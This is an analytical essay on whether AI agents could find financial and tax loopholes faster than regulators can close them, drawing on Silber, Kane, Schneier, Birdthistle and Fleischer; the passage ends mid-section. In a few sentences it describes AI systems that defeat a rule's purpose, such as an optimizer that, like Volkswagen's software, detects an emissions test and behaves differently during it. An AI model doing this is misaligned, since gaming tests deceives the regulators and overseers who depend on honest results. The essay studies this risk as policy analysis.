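# AI agents searching for regulatory loopholes, and how fast regulators can respond

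## How firms work around financial rules, and how regulators answer

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule without changing its economic substance. It often relies on a loophole, a gap that lets someone comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Flood (1992), in *Two Faces of Financial Innovation*, lists medieval schemes for getting around the Christian and Islamic bans on usury among the early innovations of finance. Banks, funds and insurers today use new contracts, new subsidiaries and new labels for familiar products. Officials eventually respond with a repair, a change to the rule that closes a known loophole, and firms look for another.

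One turn of this cycle has usually taken years, but AI could speed up the firms' side. An optimizing AI agent is an AI system that acts by itself to raise some measured result, such as profit. In principle, it could search a rulebook continuously, draft products that fit the wording and act on the best of them the same day. *When the Red Queen Stumbles*, a self-published preprint, compares firms that adapt by algorithm in days with regulators that adapt in years. It argues that the two sides stop adapting to each other entirely once firms are more than 100 times faster. The figures of days and years are only orders of magnitude, and the threshold is the preprint's own proposal. The idea that firms outpace their regulators is much older than AI, and the two economists who did most to explain the cycle were writing about banks in the 1970s and 1980s.

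### When a workaround pays

William Silber set out his theory of constraint-induced innovation in 1975 and returned to it in *The Process of Financial Innovation* (Silber, 1983). The theory holds that firms invent new products when a constraint becomes costly to them. *Financial Innovations in a Programming Framework* (Vlachakis, 1990), a doctoral thesis on the London clearing banks, gives a full account of it. A financial firm tries to do as well as it can within limits set by regulators, the market and its own policies. An outside change can make the firm worse off, and the firm then innovates to get back to where it was. Or the change can raise the cost of staying within one of the limits, and escaping that limit then becomes a profit opportunity.

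Silber named six conditions that tend to set this off, including a new regulation. The others are a fall in the firm's growth rate, larger swings in major items on its balance sheet, a change in competition, sharply rising yields on the assets it holds, and a technological breakthrough that alters its costs or its options. So a rule that has not changed for decades can become worth escaping when one of these other conditions arises.

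Suppose a law caps interest on savings at 5.25 percent. If short-term government debt yields 6 percent, the difference on $100 million of savings is $750,000 a year, which anyone who gets around the cap can split with the savers. If the yield is 12 percent, the difference is $6.75 million. A workaround that costs $2 million a year to run would lose money at 6 percent but make money at 12 percent, even though the cap hasn't changed.

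Linear programming, a method for finding the most profitable plan within fixed limits, can measure this. The shadow price of a limit is the amount by which the best attainable profit would rise if the limit were loosened by one unit. It is zero when the limit does not bind and rises as the limit becomes more restrictive. *Financial innovation* (Ben-Horim and Silber, 1977) used this method to test the theory. In 1990, Vlachakis still counted the paper among the very few attempts to test any theory of financial innovation against data, so the evidence for one of the leading theories is thin.

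Technology is another possible cause of new financial instruments. Vlachakis reports that Ian Cooper, writing in the 1980s, thought computing and telecommunications mattered most, because many of the new instruments would have been very hard to run without them. The two explanations are compatible. In *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a chapter about the barriers US law had created between banking, insurance and securities, the economist Edward Kane argues that a rule shutting a firm out of a market holds only while perfect circumvention costs more than the extra profit from entering. Kane thought that profit came mainly from producing two things together more cheaply than apart. If C₁(X₁) and C₂(X₂) are the costs of producing each line of business alone and C(X₁, X₂) is the cost of producing both in one firm, the saving is C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) − C(X₁, X₂). Technology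 can weaken the rule by raising the saving or lowering the cost of circumvention. Kane thought the cost of circumvention had fallen steadily for twenty years, to the point where a firm could legally do most of what the law prohibited by adjusting its corporate form and relabelling its products.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Silber writes mostly about the firm, while Kane examines how firms and officials respond to each other, a process he called the regulatory dialectic and modelled on Hegel. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011) treats regulation as the thesis, avoidance and lobbying as the antithesis, and re-regulation as the synthesis, which becomes the thesis for the next round. The simplest case is tax, where Flood describes taxpayers who exploit a gap, a government that legislates to close it, and taxpayers who find new incentives in the revised code and start again.

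Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, calls the contest between firms and regulators a game with no stationary equilibrium, so regulators never reach a final rulebook without gaps. He distinguishes evasion, which breaks a rule, from avoidance, which follows the rule's wording but frustrates its intent. Avoidance and the lobbying that accompanies it happen "rapidly and creatively", while re-regulation usually takes considerable time.

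Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, offered a reason why regulators might respond more slowly than firms. He looked at US deposit institutions in the 1960s and 1970s, when technology and markets were changing faster and the pace of future change was uncertain. He hypothesized that bank managers, on average, adapt to such conditions more efficiently than the managers of the banking agencies. If he is right, faster and less certain change makes firms respond sooner and regulators respond later. He concluded that traditional banking regulation "can be overwhelmed". Kane did not measure this difference in adaptive skill, but assumed it as part of the dialectic to explain two decades of history.

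Some of the reasons Kane gives for it in his other writings are legal and political. Officials are reluctant to hunt for loopholes in advance, or to close one before they have taken time to understand its effects. Kane compares them with parents, who can punish a child after the fact for finding a clever way around a rule, as if the child had disobeyed it. Regulators in a democracy generally can't do that, because firms have rights of appeal and can lobby and help to vote in a friendlier government. Lobbyists also write some loopholes into the rules from the start, and the industry then treats them as entitlements.

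Delay by regulators also leads to more delay, because workarounds spread in the meantime. Kane's example is CDARS, a network through which banks swap slices of a large deposit so that each slice stays under the federal insurance limit. A single depositor could insure up to $50 million this way, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane writes that an innovation this common has something like a squatter's right, since authorities hesitate to roll it back.

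The remaining reasons come from agencies' own incentives. Kane's chapter on the financial services industry assumes that an agency head tries to maximise the agency's "span of control", meaning the firms and markets it governs and the instruments it has for steering them. An agency gains budget and standing when its firms win business from firms under another regulator. It loses political weight when business shifts sharply among its own firms and sets them against each other. Agencies respond quickly to an innovation that has only one of these effects, but slowly and weakly to one that has both.

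The same chapter qualifies the 1981 claim. Kane thought that the overlapping American agencies, which critics accused of a "competition in laxity", adjusted their rules sooner than a single regulator would, because firms could leave a regulator that served them badly. On his view, how far agencies trail firms depends on how a country organises its regulators.

### Two lags

Kane's claim is about two different stretches of time. The avoidance lag runs from a rule taking effect to a workaround being in use. The response lag runs from the workaround's first use to the taking effect of a rule that closes it. The response lag has four stages:

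- noticing, when officials learn that the workaround exists and what it does
- deciding, when whoever has the power to act settles on acting, and on what to do
- drafting, when they write the new rule and take it through the required procedure
- bringing into force, when the rule starts to bind, often after a transition period

The stages can overlap, since an agency may well draft before it makes a final decision. They also involve different people, and speeding up one stage does not necessarily speed up the next.

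How much of the time a rule works depends on both lags. Suppose a rule works fully during its avoidance lag and not at all during the response lag, and every repair leaves another gap. With an avoidance lag of ten years and a response lag of five, the rule works two-thirds of the time. Cutting the response lag to one year raises that to 91 percent. If the avoidance lag shrinks to one week, the rule works 0.4 percent of the time with a five-year response lag and about 2 percent with a one-year lag, so the same improvement by the regulator adds less than two percentage points. These assumptions are pessimistic, because many workarounds divert only part of the business and some repairs hold. Still, this is the situation people have in mind when they worry about AI agents and loopholes.

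### Regulation Q, from rule to repair

The standard example of the dialectic is the American cap on deposit interest. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts. Banks then had a legal monopoly over checking, according to a 1981 article in the magazine Regulation. The Act also required the Federal Reserve to limit the rates that banks paid on savings, which it did through Regulation Q. In 1966 Congress extended rate ceilings to savings and loans, which specialised in home mortgages.

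For a long time the ceilings cost savers and banks little, because market rates were low. That changed as inflation began climbing after the mid-1960s. It passed 13 percent in 1980, while savings accounts paid a little over 5 percent. Money left in such an account for a year at that peak lost around 7 percent of its buying power.

The workaround was the money market fund, a mutual fund that buys short-term debt and lets customers withdraw money on demand, often by check. Its customers own shares rather than deposits, so the ceilings did not apply. The first funds opened in the early 1970s, and a table in the Congressional Research Service's *The Changing World of Financial Intermediaries and Related Institutions* (1982) tracks their assets from December 1974. The growth came in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when, according to Flood, inflation and the ceilings had their combined effect.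 According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Banking Deregulation*, an advocacy paper, the funds grew from $4 billion in 1978 to $185 billion at the end of 1981.

Regulators had helped make the funds attractive. Between 1970 and 1973 they lifted the interest rate ceilings on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more, so that big banks could compete for corporate money. According to Kane, this went through easily because it helped an important group of banks and seemed to threaten no other deposit institution in the short run. But a fund could pool the money of small savers, buy large certificates with it and pass on the market rate. Savings then moved from capped deposits at small banks and savings and loans into uncapped certificates, largely at big banks.

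The banking agencies had much more trouble with the funds themselves, which came under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agencies needed a new statute to restrain the funds, and Kane reports that the SEC "energetically opposed" their attempts to get it. Meanwhile, bankers were changing their minds about the ceilings, which had long spared them from bidding against each other for deposits. Horvitz, in *Technological Innovation*, dates the change to the late 1970s, when the funds were paying small savers market rates and the banks could not.

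In 1980 Congress passed a law that began a six-year phase-out of the ceilings and allowed NOW accounts, in effect checking accounts that pay interest, nationwide. The funds kept their advantage in the meantime, and in 1981, according to Regulation, both banks and savings and loans wanted the government to restrict the funds. Instead, the Garn–St Germain Act, signed on October 15, 1982, ordered regulators to create a bank account that could compete directly with them. Banks began offering it on December 14.

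By the definitions above, the avoidance lag was close to forty years, though for most of that time there was little to avoid. It was about five years if counted from the second half of the 1960s, when the ceilings began to bind. The response lag was at least eight years, from December 1974 to December 1982, and closer to ten if counted from the first funds. Regulators can have spent very little of that time noticing the funds, which registered with a federal agency and sold their shares to the public. Bringing the new account into force took two months. Most of the delay came from deciding what to do, as two sets of regulators disagreed, an industry wanted protection, and the legislature took two attempts.

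It is harder to say how much harm the delay did. An essay for BBVA OpenMind treats the deposit ceilings as a bad rule that firms were right to circumvent, unlike bank capital standards, which it considers harmful to evade. Kane's analysis of the savings and loan industry found that the ceilings gave it only minor and temporary help, and that federal deposit guarantees kept it afloat. Small savers earned market rates for most of a decade because nobody managed to close the loophole.

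## The case that machine search will outrun rule-making

American lawmakers and regulators took eight to ten years to respond to a single workaround, the money market fund. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, thinks AI systems could find hundreds of workarounds, far more than any government could handle. He made the case in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) and has returned to it several times in 2026. William Birdthistle, who teaches at the University of Chicago Law School, reaches a similar conclusion about securities regulators. His essay "Innovation by Inundation" (*University of Chicago Business Law Review*, Volume 5.2, 2026) concerns how fast money can now flow through a loophole once somebody has found it, and has little to do with AI.

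Together, the two make an argument with four steps:

1. AI makes it cheap to search a body of rules for loopholes.
2. Many firms search at once.
3. A firm that finds a loophole can use it on a large scale before officials notice.
4. Officials can close only so many loopholes a year, and that number stays the same.

If all four hold, firms open loopholes faster than officials close them, and the number in use keeps growing.

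### Cheap search by many firms

Schneier treats a tax code as a computer program that takes a year's financial information and returns the tax owed. Some mistakes in programs are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit. Tax loopholes are the legal equivalent, and thousands of attorneys and accountants already search the code line by line for them.

Some loopholes arise from the way several rules interact. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which technology companies used to move profits to low-tax jurisdictions through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, depended on how the tax laws of several countries fitted together. People have trouble finding such loopholes because there are so many combinations of rules to check. A rulebook with 1,000 provisions has 499,500 pairs of provisions and about 166 million sets of three. American tax law, with its regulations and rulings, is about 70,000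 pages long. No law firm could check every combination, but a machine might check a good share of them. Nobody knows how many would contain anything useful.

According to Schneier, people who look for loopholes need expertise, time, creativity and luck, and worry about their reputations and about punishment. He expects AI systems to be free of these limits. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers knowingly cheated by writing software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without any notion of cheating. Kane would call Volkswagen's conduct evasion rather than avoidance because it broke the law. But a system that did not notice it was cheating would not notice that it was defeating a rule's purpose either. Researchers have since studied language models that defeat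 the purpose of rules, under the name societal hacking.

In 2021 Schneier still called a world full of AI hackers a science-fiction problem, though not a stupid one. He wrote that to find a new exploit, an AI system needs rules in a form it can process, a goal, and feedback on its performance. He expected finance to come first because its rules are already close to algorithms, and he imagined giving a system the world's laws, live financial data and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Most other rules seemed to him too ambiguous for machines, which he thought would protect them in the near term.

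That defence looks weaker now that language models can work directly on legal prose. Schneier made the comparison with software again in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026). Mozilla had used Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier thinks the same abilities almost certainly apply to tax law, and asks whether AI systems will find ten new loopholes, a hundred or a thousand. He is also confident that the big investment banks are already running such searches in secret, but he gives no evidence.

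The article has better support for the second step. Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Mythos. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable at this kind of work. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. So if one developer held back a model, that would probably not limit the search to a few organizations.

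Exploits are easier to test in software than in law. A programmer can run one and see at once whether it works, while the author of a tax scheme may have to wait for an audit or a court. Still, there is some evidence that AI can find loopholes in law too. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) quotes members of a German project who used language models to look for vulnerabilities in German law. They report finding "a substantial number" that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded before, and they published a selection with a potential exploit for each.

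The project's members also offer a reply to the argument. They write that courts absorb most exploits by interpreting the law, and that vulnerabilities rarely come up. They think AI could make vulnerabilities come up more often. A list of potential exploits does not show whether courts could still absorb them if they arrived in large numbers.

Others made the same case in the autumn of 2026. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them. In November, Schneier published his August keynote at the DEF CON security conference as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). He says that what he once called science fiction has become increasingly common, "especially in the past year", and that the trend does not depend on a major breakthrough in AI.

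### Speed as a means of arbitrage

The third step is that automation can let many more people use a gap once someone has found it. Schneier's example is DoNotPay, an automated service for contesting parking tickets, which he credits with helping to overturn hundreds of thousands of tickets in cities such as London and New York. Drivers could always contest a ticket, but many would not have thought it worth the trouble before automation removed most of it. Similarly, a loophole that does the public little harm while a few specialists use it can do a great deal of harm once anyone can use it.

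Birdthistle thinks speed has itself become a way of escaping regulation. In what he calls inundation, money arrives so quickly and in such volume that regulators lose the options they started with. This differs from the usual complaint that law trails behind markets and catches up later. His example of the older, slower pattern is exchange-traded funds, whose shares investors can buy and sell all day. The industry asked the SEC for permission and received the first exemption in 1992. The agency then worked through dozens of individual orders before adopting a general rule in 2019.

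An initial coin offering (ICO) sells newly created digital tokens to the public, often with a white paper in place of the registration statement that securities law requires. In 2017, hundreds of ICOs raised billions of dollars within months. The SEC published a report that year on one early case, the DAO, but Birdthistle argues that ICOs had already spread too far by then. A new rule normally takes the agency 18 to 24 months, so it would have come too late.

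His other large example is the special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business. The merger gives the business a listing without its own public offering. SPACs raised nearly $100 billion in a single year in the early 2020s and collapsed soon afterwards.

In this account, a product is harder to stop once it is large, because closing the gap it uses would then harm many customers and legitimate firms. Officials must either approve it late or face accusations of "industry infanticide". Kane made a similar point about the deposit-swapping network CDARS. Birdthistle adds that some promoters appear to have learned this and may now be deliberately trying to grow fast.

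His episodes fit that reading, but they do not show what the promoters intended, and much of the essay is worded cautiously. SPACs are the weaker example because they registered their share offerings with the SEC and, by Birdthistle's own account, the market helped end the boom. AI appears in the essay mainly as one of the tools people can now use to program a new financial instrument, alongside social media for promoting it and digital payments for collecting the money.

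Suppose that $10 million of business moves through a new gap and that regulators need two years to close it. If the business doubles every year, it will reach $40 million by then. If it doubles every quarter, it will reach $2.56 billion. Regulators will face much stronger opposition to closing the larger gap, and doing so may well take longer than two years.

### How many loopholes stay open

The fourth step is about governments' capacity to handle loopholes, which they developed when only people were looking for them. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, a short version of the 2021 report, Schneier writes that the US tax authority, the IRS, cannot deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands. He does not estimate how many it deals with now. He notes that software companies can issue a fix in days, while countries generally take years to amend their tax codes as lobbyists press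 legislators to leave them unchanged.

Regulators can close some loopholes much faster. After a 2017 law capped the federal deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills early. The IRS announced on December 27, 2017 that most such payments would not qualify. It could act quickly because it only had to explain how existing law applied. But Schneier argues that many loopholes are written into the statute itself, so an announcement cannot remove them.

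A simple formula shows how search and repair interact. Queueing theorists know it as Little's law:

loopholes open at one time = loopholes found per year × years each stays open

A loophole counts as open from the day someone finds it until a fix takes effect. The formula describes long-run averages and applies only if officials close loopholes as fast as firms find them. The numbers in this table are invented.

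| Found per year | Closed per year | Time each stays open | Open at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 years | 8 |
| 400 | 400 | 2 years | 800 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 week | about 8 |
| 400 | 10 | keeps rising | 390 more every year |

If firms find a hundred times as many loopholes, officials have to cut their response lag from two years to roughly a week to keep the number of open loopholes at eight.

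The second row makes a generous assumption about the regulator's capacity. Each repair still takes two years, but the agency completes 400 a year instead of four, which would require either far more staff or far less work on each repair. The last row instead limits the agency to ten repairs a year. That is more than enough when firms find four loopholes a year, but when they find 400, the backlog grows by 390 every year. After one year the backlog would already take the agency 39 years to clear, and after five years it reaches 1,950 loopholes.

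Schneier's argument depends at least as much on how many repairs an agency can complete in a year as on the response lag, which is the usual complaint about slow regulators. If the agency in the last row shortened the legally required waiting periods, each repair would take effect sooner, but the backlog would still grow by 390 a year as long as its staff could prepare only ten repairs a year.

### What the arithmetic assumes

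The figure of 400 a year holds only if there are many loopholes and firms don't find the same ones. Suppose 100 firms each find four loopholes a year, at random and independently. If the rulebook contains 10,000, they will find about 392 different ones in the first year. If it contains 50, they will find practically all of them that year, and an agency that closes ten a year will finish in five. The second result assumes that repairs open no new gaps, but in Kane's dialectic they do. Even so, the number of loopholes matters a great deal, and neither Schneier nor Birdthistle estimates it.

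People who favour rules that do not depend on quick repair dispute this assumption. If a law states an aim and lets a judge apply it afterwards, a scheme that defeats the aim can fail in court without anyone changing the law, so fewer gaps matter. In his 2021 report, Schneier says that flexible norms leave more loopholes than rigid rules because they are more open to interpretation, but also that ambiguity protects a system against AI. Both could be true if vague rules contain more gaps but make it harder for a machine to tell which of them would work.

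Some people argue that rule-makers can speed up too, and Schneier partly agrees. Lawmakers could run the same search on a bill before they pass it, and he expects the defence to win in the end, provided governments also learn to repair their rules faster. He sees the danger mainly in the transition, when AI systems can search decades of old law that nobody has checked this way. His claim is therefore narrower than his language about unmanageable hacking suggests, but a transition that covers every existing tax and financial rule could still last a long time.

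The table also treats every loophole as equally worth using. Suppose instead that the ten largest of each year's 400 account for 80 percent of the money lost. An agency that closed those ten would prevent most of the losses, even as the number of open loopholes kept rising. But it would first have to identify those ten, and Birdthistle's examples suggest that officials often learn which loopholes matter most only after the money has moved.

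The position that search was never the slow step rests on the work needed to use a loophole once it is found. Schneier himself expects AI systems to produce plenty of tricks that do not work, and says attorneys and accountants will still have to verify the rest, justify them and market them to wealthy clients. If a firm can take only a few schemes a year through that work, easier search gives it more ideas to choose from but may hardly change the number of workarounds in use.

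## The case that finding loopholes is not the slow step

In the early 1980s the economist Joseph Stiglitz described four techniques that would let investors avoid all tax on their investment income and wages. The techniques were public, but people kept paying income tax because the techniques depended on perfectly efficient capital markets. Victor Fleischer, a tax law professor, uses this example in "Regulatory Arbitrage" (Texas Law Review, December 2010) and writes that "countless brilliant plans" reduced regulatory costs on paper and then failed because of practical problems.

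People who think finding loopholes was never the slow step can accept that machines search well, because they claim that most of the time, money and risk come after a loophole is found. Fleischer cites 1988 work by Ronald Gilson, Myron Scholes and Mark Wolfson, who found that companies collected far less than all the tax gains available from takeovers. The three thought the costs of arranging a deal and learning enough about the other side used up much of the benefit.

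Another reason to think that finding loopholes is not the slow step is that a loophole can stay profitable after everyone knows about it. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders who exploit a price difference make it disappear, so the first to find it earns the most. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap in this way, because two economically equivalent deals can keep different prices for as long as they bear different regulatory costs. But loopholes found by AI systems could also stay profitable after becoming widely known.

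### What stops a good idea

Fleischer interviewed about a dozen tax and corporate lawyers at top New York firms, chosen because he knew them and they would speak freely. He offers the interviews as illustration, not data. His main claim is that changing a deal to escape a rule usually makes the deal otherwise worse, for example riskier or harder to understand. Firms go ahead when the regulatory saving outweighs these drawbacks.

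One of his examples involves a 30 percent US tax on dividends paid to foreign investors. Some investors avoided it with a total-return swap, a contract in which an investment bank pays the investor whatever the shares would have paid, without the investor owning them. On $1 million of dividends, the swap saved $300,000. The investor had to pay the bank a fee, spend money on understanding and monitoring the contract, give up the votes attached to the shares and take the risk that the bank would default. If all that cost $100,000, the investor still came out $200,000 ahead. An investor with $20,000 of dividends could save only $6,000, which might not cover the legal advice.

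Some costs arise inside the firm, including agency costs, the losses shareholders bear because they cannot fully control managers. A structure that confuses tax officials can also hide what managers take for themselves, so shareholders may mark down the shares even as the tax bill falls. Michelle Hanlon and Joel Slemrod found that the fall in share price associated with tax avoidance was smaller at well-governed firms. Another study that Fleischer cites found that private firms backed by private equity funds paid 14.2 percent less income tax per dollar of pre-tax income than other private firms.

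Complexity also limits how many schemes a company can run at once, a constraint that Fleischer calls opacity costs. When the energy company Enron collapsed, it had more than 3,000 off-balance-sheet arrangements, and even its executives could not understand all of them together. But Enron lasted a long time before it collapsed, and Fleischer concedes that shareholders seem less worried about opacity than they should be.

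The law can also make loopholes harder to use. In the 1970s and early 1980s, wealthy doctors and lawyers bought into ventures such as alpaca farms to get losses, mainly on paper, that they could deduct from their other income. Congress then restricted such deductions for people who took no active part in the business. Fleischer thinks this worked because spending ten hours a month at an alpaca farm is a burden for a busy doctor. An AI system that designed a better tax shelter would not reduce the time the doctor had to spend there.

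He expects much less from lawyers' consciences and professional standards, which he calls "almost trivial" as constraints. Law firms want to protect their reputations, but clients now spread their work among many firms and can shop for a favourable opinion. Politics matters more, because executives worry about how a deal will look to legislators and customers. Companies with good political connections can often negotiate over how officials will treat a new structure.

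In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the corporate law scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks why technology companies don't engage in more regulatory arbitrage. Her paper *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* adds two constraints to Fleischer's. A company needs a social licence, meaning that the public has to tolerate what it does. Laws also come bundled with resources, so a company that chooses one country's lighter rule may have to give up something useful that another country offers.

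### One scheme from idea to income

Banks must fund part of their business with capital that can absorb losses, and regulators count the most reliable kind as Tier 1 capital. Shareholders' money qualifies, but companies cannot deduct dividends from their taxable income as they can interest. Many US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, therefore issued trust-preferred securities, which were debt for tax purposes but still counted as Tier 1 capital. A company that raised $100 million this way at 8 percent would pay investors $8 million a year, and deducting that at a 35 percent corporate tax rate would save it $2.8 million a year.

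To earn that saving, a bank's parent company had to get through several stages after someone had the idea:

1. Structure. Fleischer describes a typical deal as starting with a phone call, in which the client often has the basic economic terms already. The lawyers then look for a legal form that costs less.
2. Legal opinion. A law firm states in writing how likely the tax treatment is to survive a challenge. Several partners may have to approve a new structure, because the firm's reputation depends on it.
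3. Entity and approval. The company sets up a trust to issue the securities. It also needs bank regulators to accept them as capital, and banks lobbied the Federal Reserve to do so.
4. Capital and customers. Investors are both in this case. They and their advisers have to understand the security and trust the issuer, and a rating agency may have to assess it.
5. Accounting. The company works out how to report the securities to shareholders, under rules that differ from those for tax and bank capital.
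6. Audit. An outside auditor examines the accounts every year. The tax authority can also challenge the deduction, usually for three years after the company files its return, so the saving is not secure when it first appears.

The stages overlap, and a new source of money or a change in ownership can make the lawyers rework the structure. Fleischer hardly says how long any stage takes, but he describes a 48-hour wait in the market for large corporate loans. Hedge funds wanted to buy pieces of new loans, but being treated as the original lenders would have raised their tax bill. They waited, then bought on the terms they had informally accepted at the start.

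Nobody can shorten that wait, because the tax treatment depends on it. The two days also require trust, since neither side has a legal duty to complete the trade. Fleischer thinks the banks would either not invite an unknown fund with unknown lawyers or insist on a binding contract.

### Which stages AI could shorten

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. The time saved can't exceed the time that part originally took. In an invented example, a scheme takes 52 weeks: 6 to find and design it, 10 to analyse it and draft the documents, and 36 waiting for regulators, auditors and investors. If an AI agent found and designed the scheme instantly, the process would still take 46 weeks. If the agent also did the analysis and drafting instantly, it would take 36.

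People who expect AI to find loopholes faster than regulators can write rules can reply that it will lower the other costs too. An agent could read a 200-page swap contract for an investor, monitor the bank's finances and explain the structure to a board. Auditors and investors could use similar systems to decide sooner. Cheaper advice could also bring in new users, as DoNotPay did for parking tickets. Fleischer contrasts a technology founder, who can pay lawyers and bankers to defer the tax on her shares, with a corner grocer, who cannot afford the fees.

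Even if each scheme still took 36 weeks, a firm might run twenty at once and finish them all in the time one takes. This works if the slow stages consist of waiting, such as the 48 hours before a hedge fund buys a loan, but not if they use up something scarce, such as the attention of a board that will approve only two unusual structures a year. The argument that machine search would not produce many more workarounds depends on such scarcity, because delay alone does not limit their number.

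Trust, capital and liability are the most plausible limits on how fast loopholes can be used once they are found. A legal opinion is worth paying for partly because the law firm will suffer if it is wrong. An AI system can write the same analysis, but it has no reputation or money to lose, so a person or company still has to take responsibility for it. One lawyer told Fleischer that clients first ask who else has used a structure, and that most do not want to be first. Investors must also risk their own money, and directors answer for the accounts.

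Officials can also refuse. In October 2024 the American banking companies FirstSun and HomeStreet announced that federal and Texas regulators wanted them to withdraw their merger application. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, used the case to illustrate the risk of regulatory arbitrage as a merger strategy. Faster drafting would not have won the companies approval.

Liability may be a weaker limit than this suggests. According to Fleischer, lawyers' professional caution had already weakened considerably, and clients pressed one firm by pointing to what another had advised. An AI system that produces a respectable argument for almost any position would make it easier for clients to apply that pressure. His interviews date from 2007 and cover a small group of elite lawyers, so they cannot show how firms behave when good legal analysis costs almost nothing.

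### Products that exist only as software

The case is weakest for products that people can launch without an institution. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, and can hold and transfer assets by itself. Someone with the code ready can issue a token, a digital unit that people can buy and trade, in a few minutes. The seller doesn't need a bank to hold the money or an underwriter to find buyers, and can skip the legal opinion and the audit, but still bears the legal risk of doing so. An AI agent with access to a funded account could in principle carry out every step.

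Software can also remove some of the need for trust that slows conventional deals. In a flash loan, a program lends money and collects repayment within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect. The lender therefore does not need to check who the borrower is, and a borrower with almost no capital can briefly control a large sum. In the hedge funds' loan trades, by contrast, each side relied on the other's reputation.

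Established companies can sometimes move nearly as fast. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives the example of Facebook, which rewrote its user terms so that less of its data fell under Europe's strict privacy rules. Facebook already had the users, subsidiaries and lawyers, so it could carry out a large scheme with a small change to a document instead of assembling a deal from nothing.

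A token earns its seller nothing unless people buy it. Many coin offerings raised money quickly in 2017, but such successes are exceptions, and many tokens find no buyers. The seller may also need an exchange or a bank to convert the proceeds into ordinary money, and either can ask questions or refuse. The people behind the sale remain liable under securities law, although officials may have trouble finding them if they are anonymous or abroad.

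Trust-preferred securities were valuable because bank regulators agreed to count them as capital, and no program can grant that status. A token offering, by contrast, can succeed if buyers arrive before anyone stops it. Fleischer's frictions therefore protect rules much better when firms need official approval than when they only need to act before officials intervene. Much of finance still has this stronger protection, since a mortgage has to be enforceable in court and an insurer has to satisfy its supervisor before it can sell a policy.

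## The case that rule-makers can speed up too

People who think rule-makers can speed up usually accept that AI will help firms search for loopholes faster, but they reject the assumption that the regulator's capacity will stay the same. An agency that completes ten repairs a year will fall behind firms that find 400 loopholes. It completes only ten because people need a long time to study a problem, write a rule and answer the public's comments on it. If AI makes it easier for firms to search a rulebook, it may also make some of this work easier for officials.

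### Which side AI helps more

The fullest statement of this view is a 2026 forum essay on whether governments can rely on law to control AI development. Its examples come mostly from export controls and arms treaties, but much of the argument also applies to finance. The essay argues that regulators will have the advantage if they adopt AI and change their procedures, but that firms will if legal institutions stay roughly as they are.

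Regulators have one advantage in that governments control the legal setting. A government can decide who hears disputes about a rule, and could send them to a specialised body so that firms can't overwhelm ordinary judges with machine-written arguments. It can also require licences, so that firms may do only what an official has approved. Gaps in a list of prohibitions are then much less useful. Banking already works partly this way, which is why banks needed the Federal Reserve to accept trust-preferred securities as capital.

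Governments also control the timing of a rule. Officials can spend months preparing it in private, and set up the office that will enforce it, before any firm sees the text. They might also have better tools, because a government could reserve the strongest AI models for itself for a while. The essay argues that six months of drafting with such a model could give regulators a lasting lead over firms with weaker ones.

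These last two advantages look weaker in ordinary financial rule-making. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it, a process called notice and comment, so firms can search the text for gaps months before it binds them. A government's lead in AI models could also be short, since Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview did not keep comparable abilities out of general use.

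The essay also lists advantages for firms, which can adopt new tools with less bureaucracy and caution than public bodies. Legal procedure is slow by design, so if officials draft a bill with the best model of 2027, firms could have better models when it comes into force three months later. Firms can read the published rules but change their own behaviour in private, and they may need only one working loophole. Most existing law has also never been searched this way, partly because many people who would gain from avoiding it couldn't afford the lawyers.

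The paper concludes that governments could protect a few high-stakes rules by controlling the legal setting, but could not protect the whole legal system this way.

Another disagreement concerns money. The essay's author thinks that some governments can buy far more legal expertise than almost any private actor. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada are more pessimistic about financial supervisors. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) says that the authorities are already losing an arms race with the private sector. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), where both work, puts the cost of a high-functioning private AI system at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Both sides could be right, because a national government has far more money than any one of its supervisors, though legislators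 would have to decide to spend it on keeping up.

The proposals for faster rule-making work on different parts of the response lag:

| Proposal | Stages it shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a draft rule with AI | Noticing, which happens before adoption | Deciding which gaps matter |
| Drafting with AI | Drafting | Deciding, consultation and review |
| Linking supervisors' AI systems to firms' | Noticing, and part of deciding | Choosing and adopting a repair |
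| Duties that start at a set size | Deciding, drafting and bringing into force | Measuring the flow of money |
| Rules written as software | Drafting and bringing into force | Noticing and deciding |

### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Officials can fix a gap in a draft rule by editing the text, but if they find it after adoption, they may have to repeat the whole rule-making procedure.

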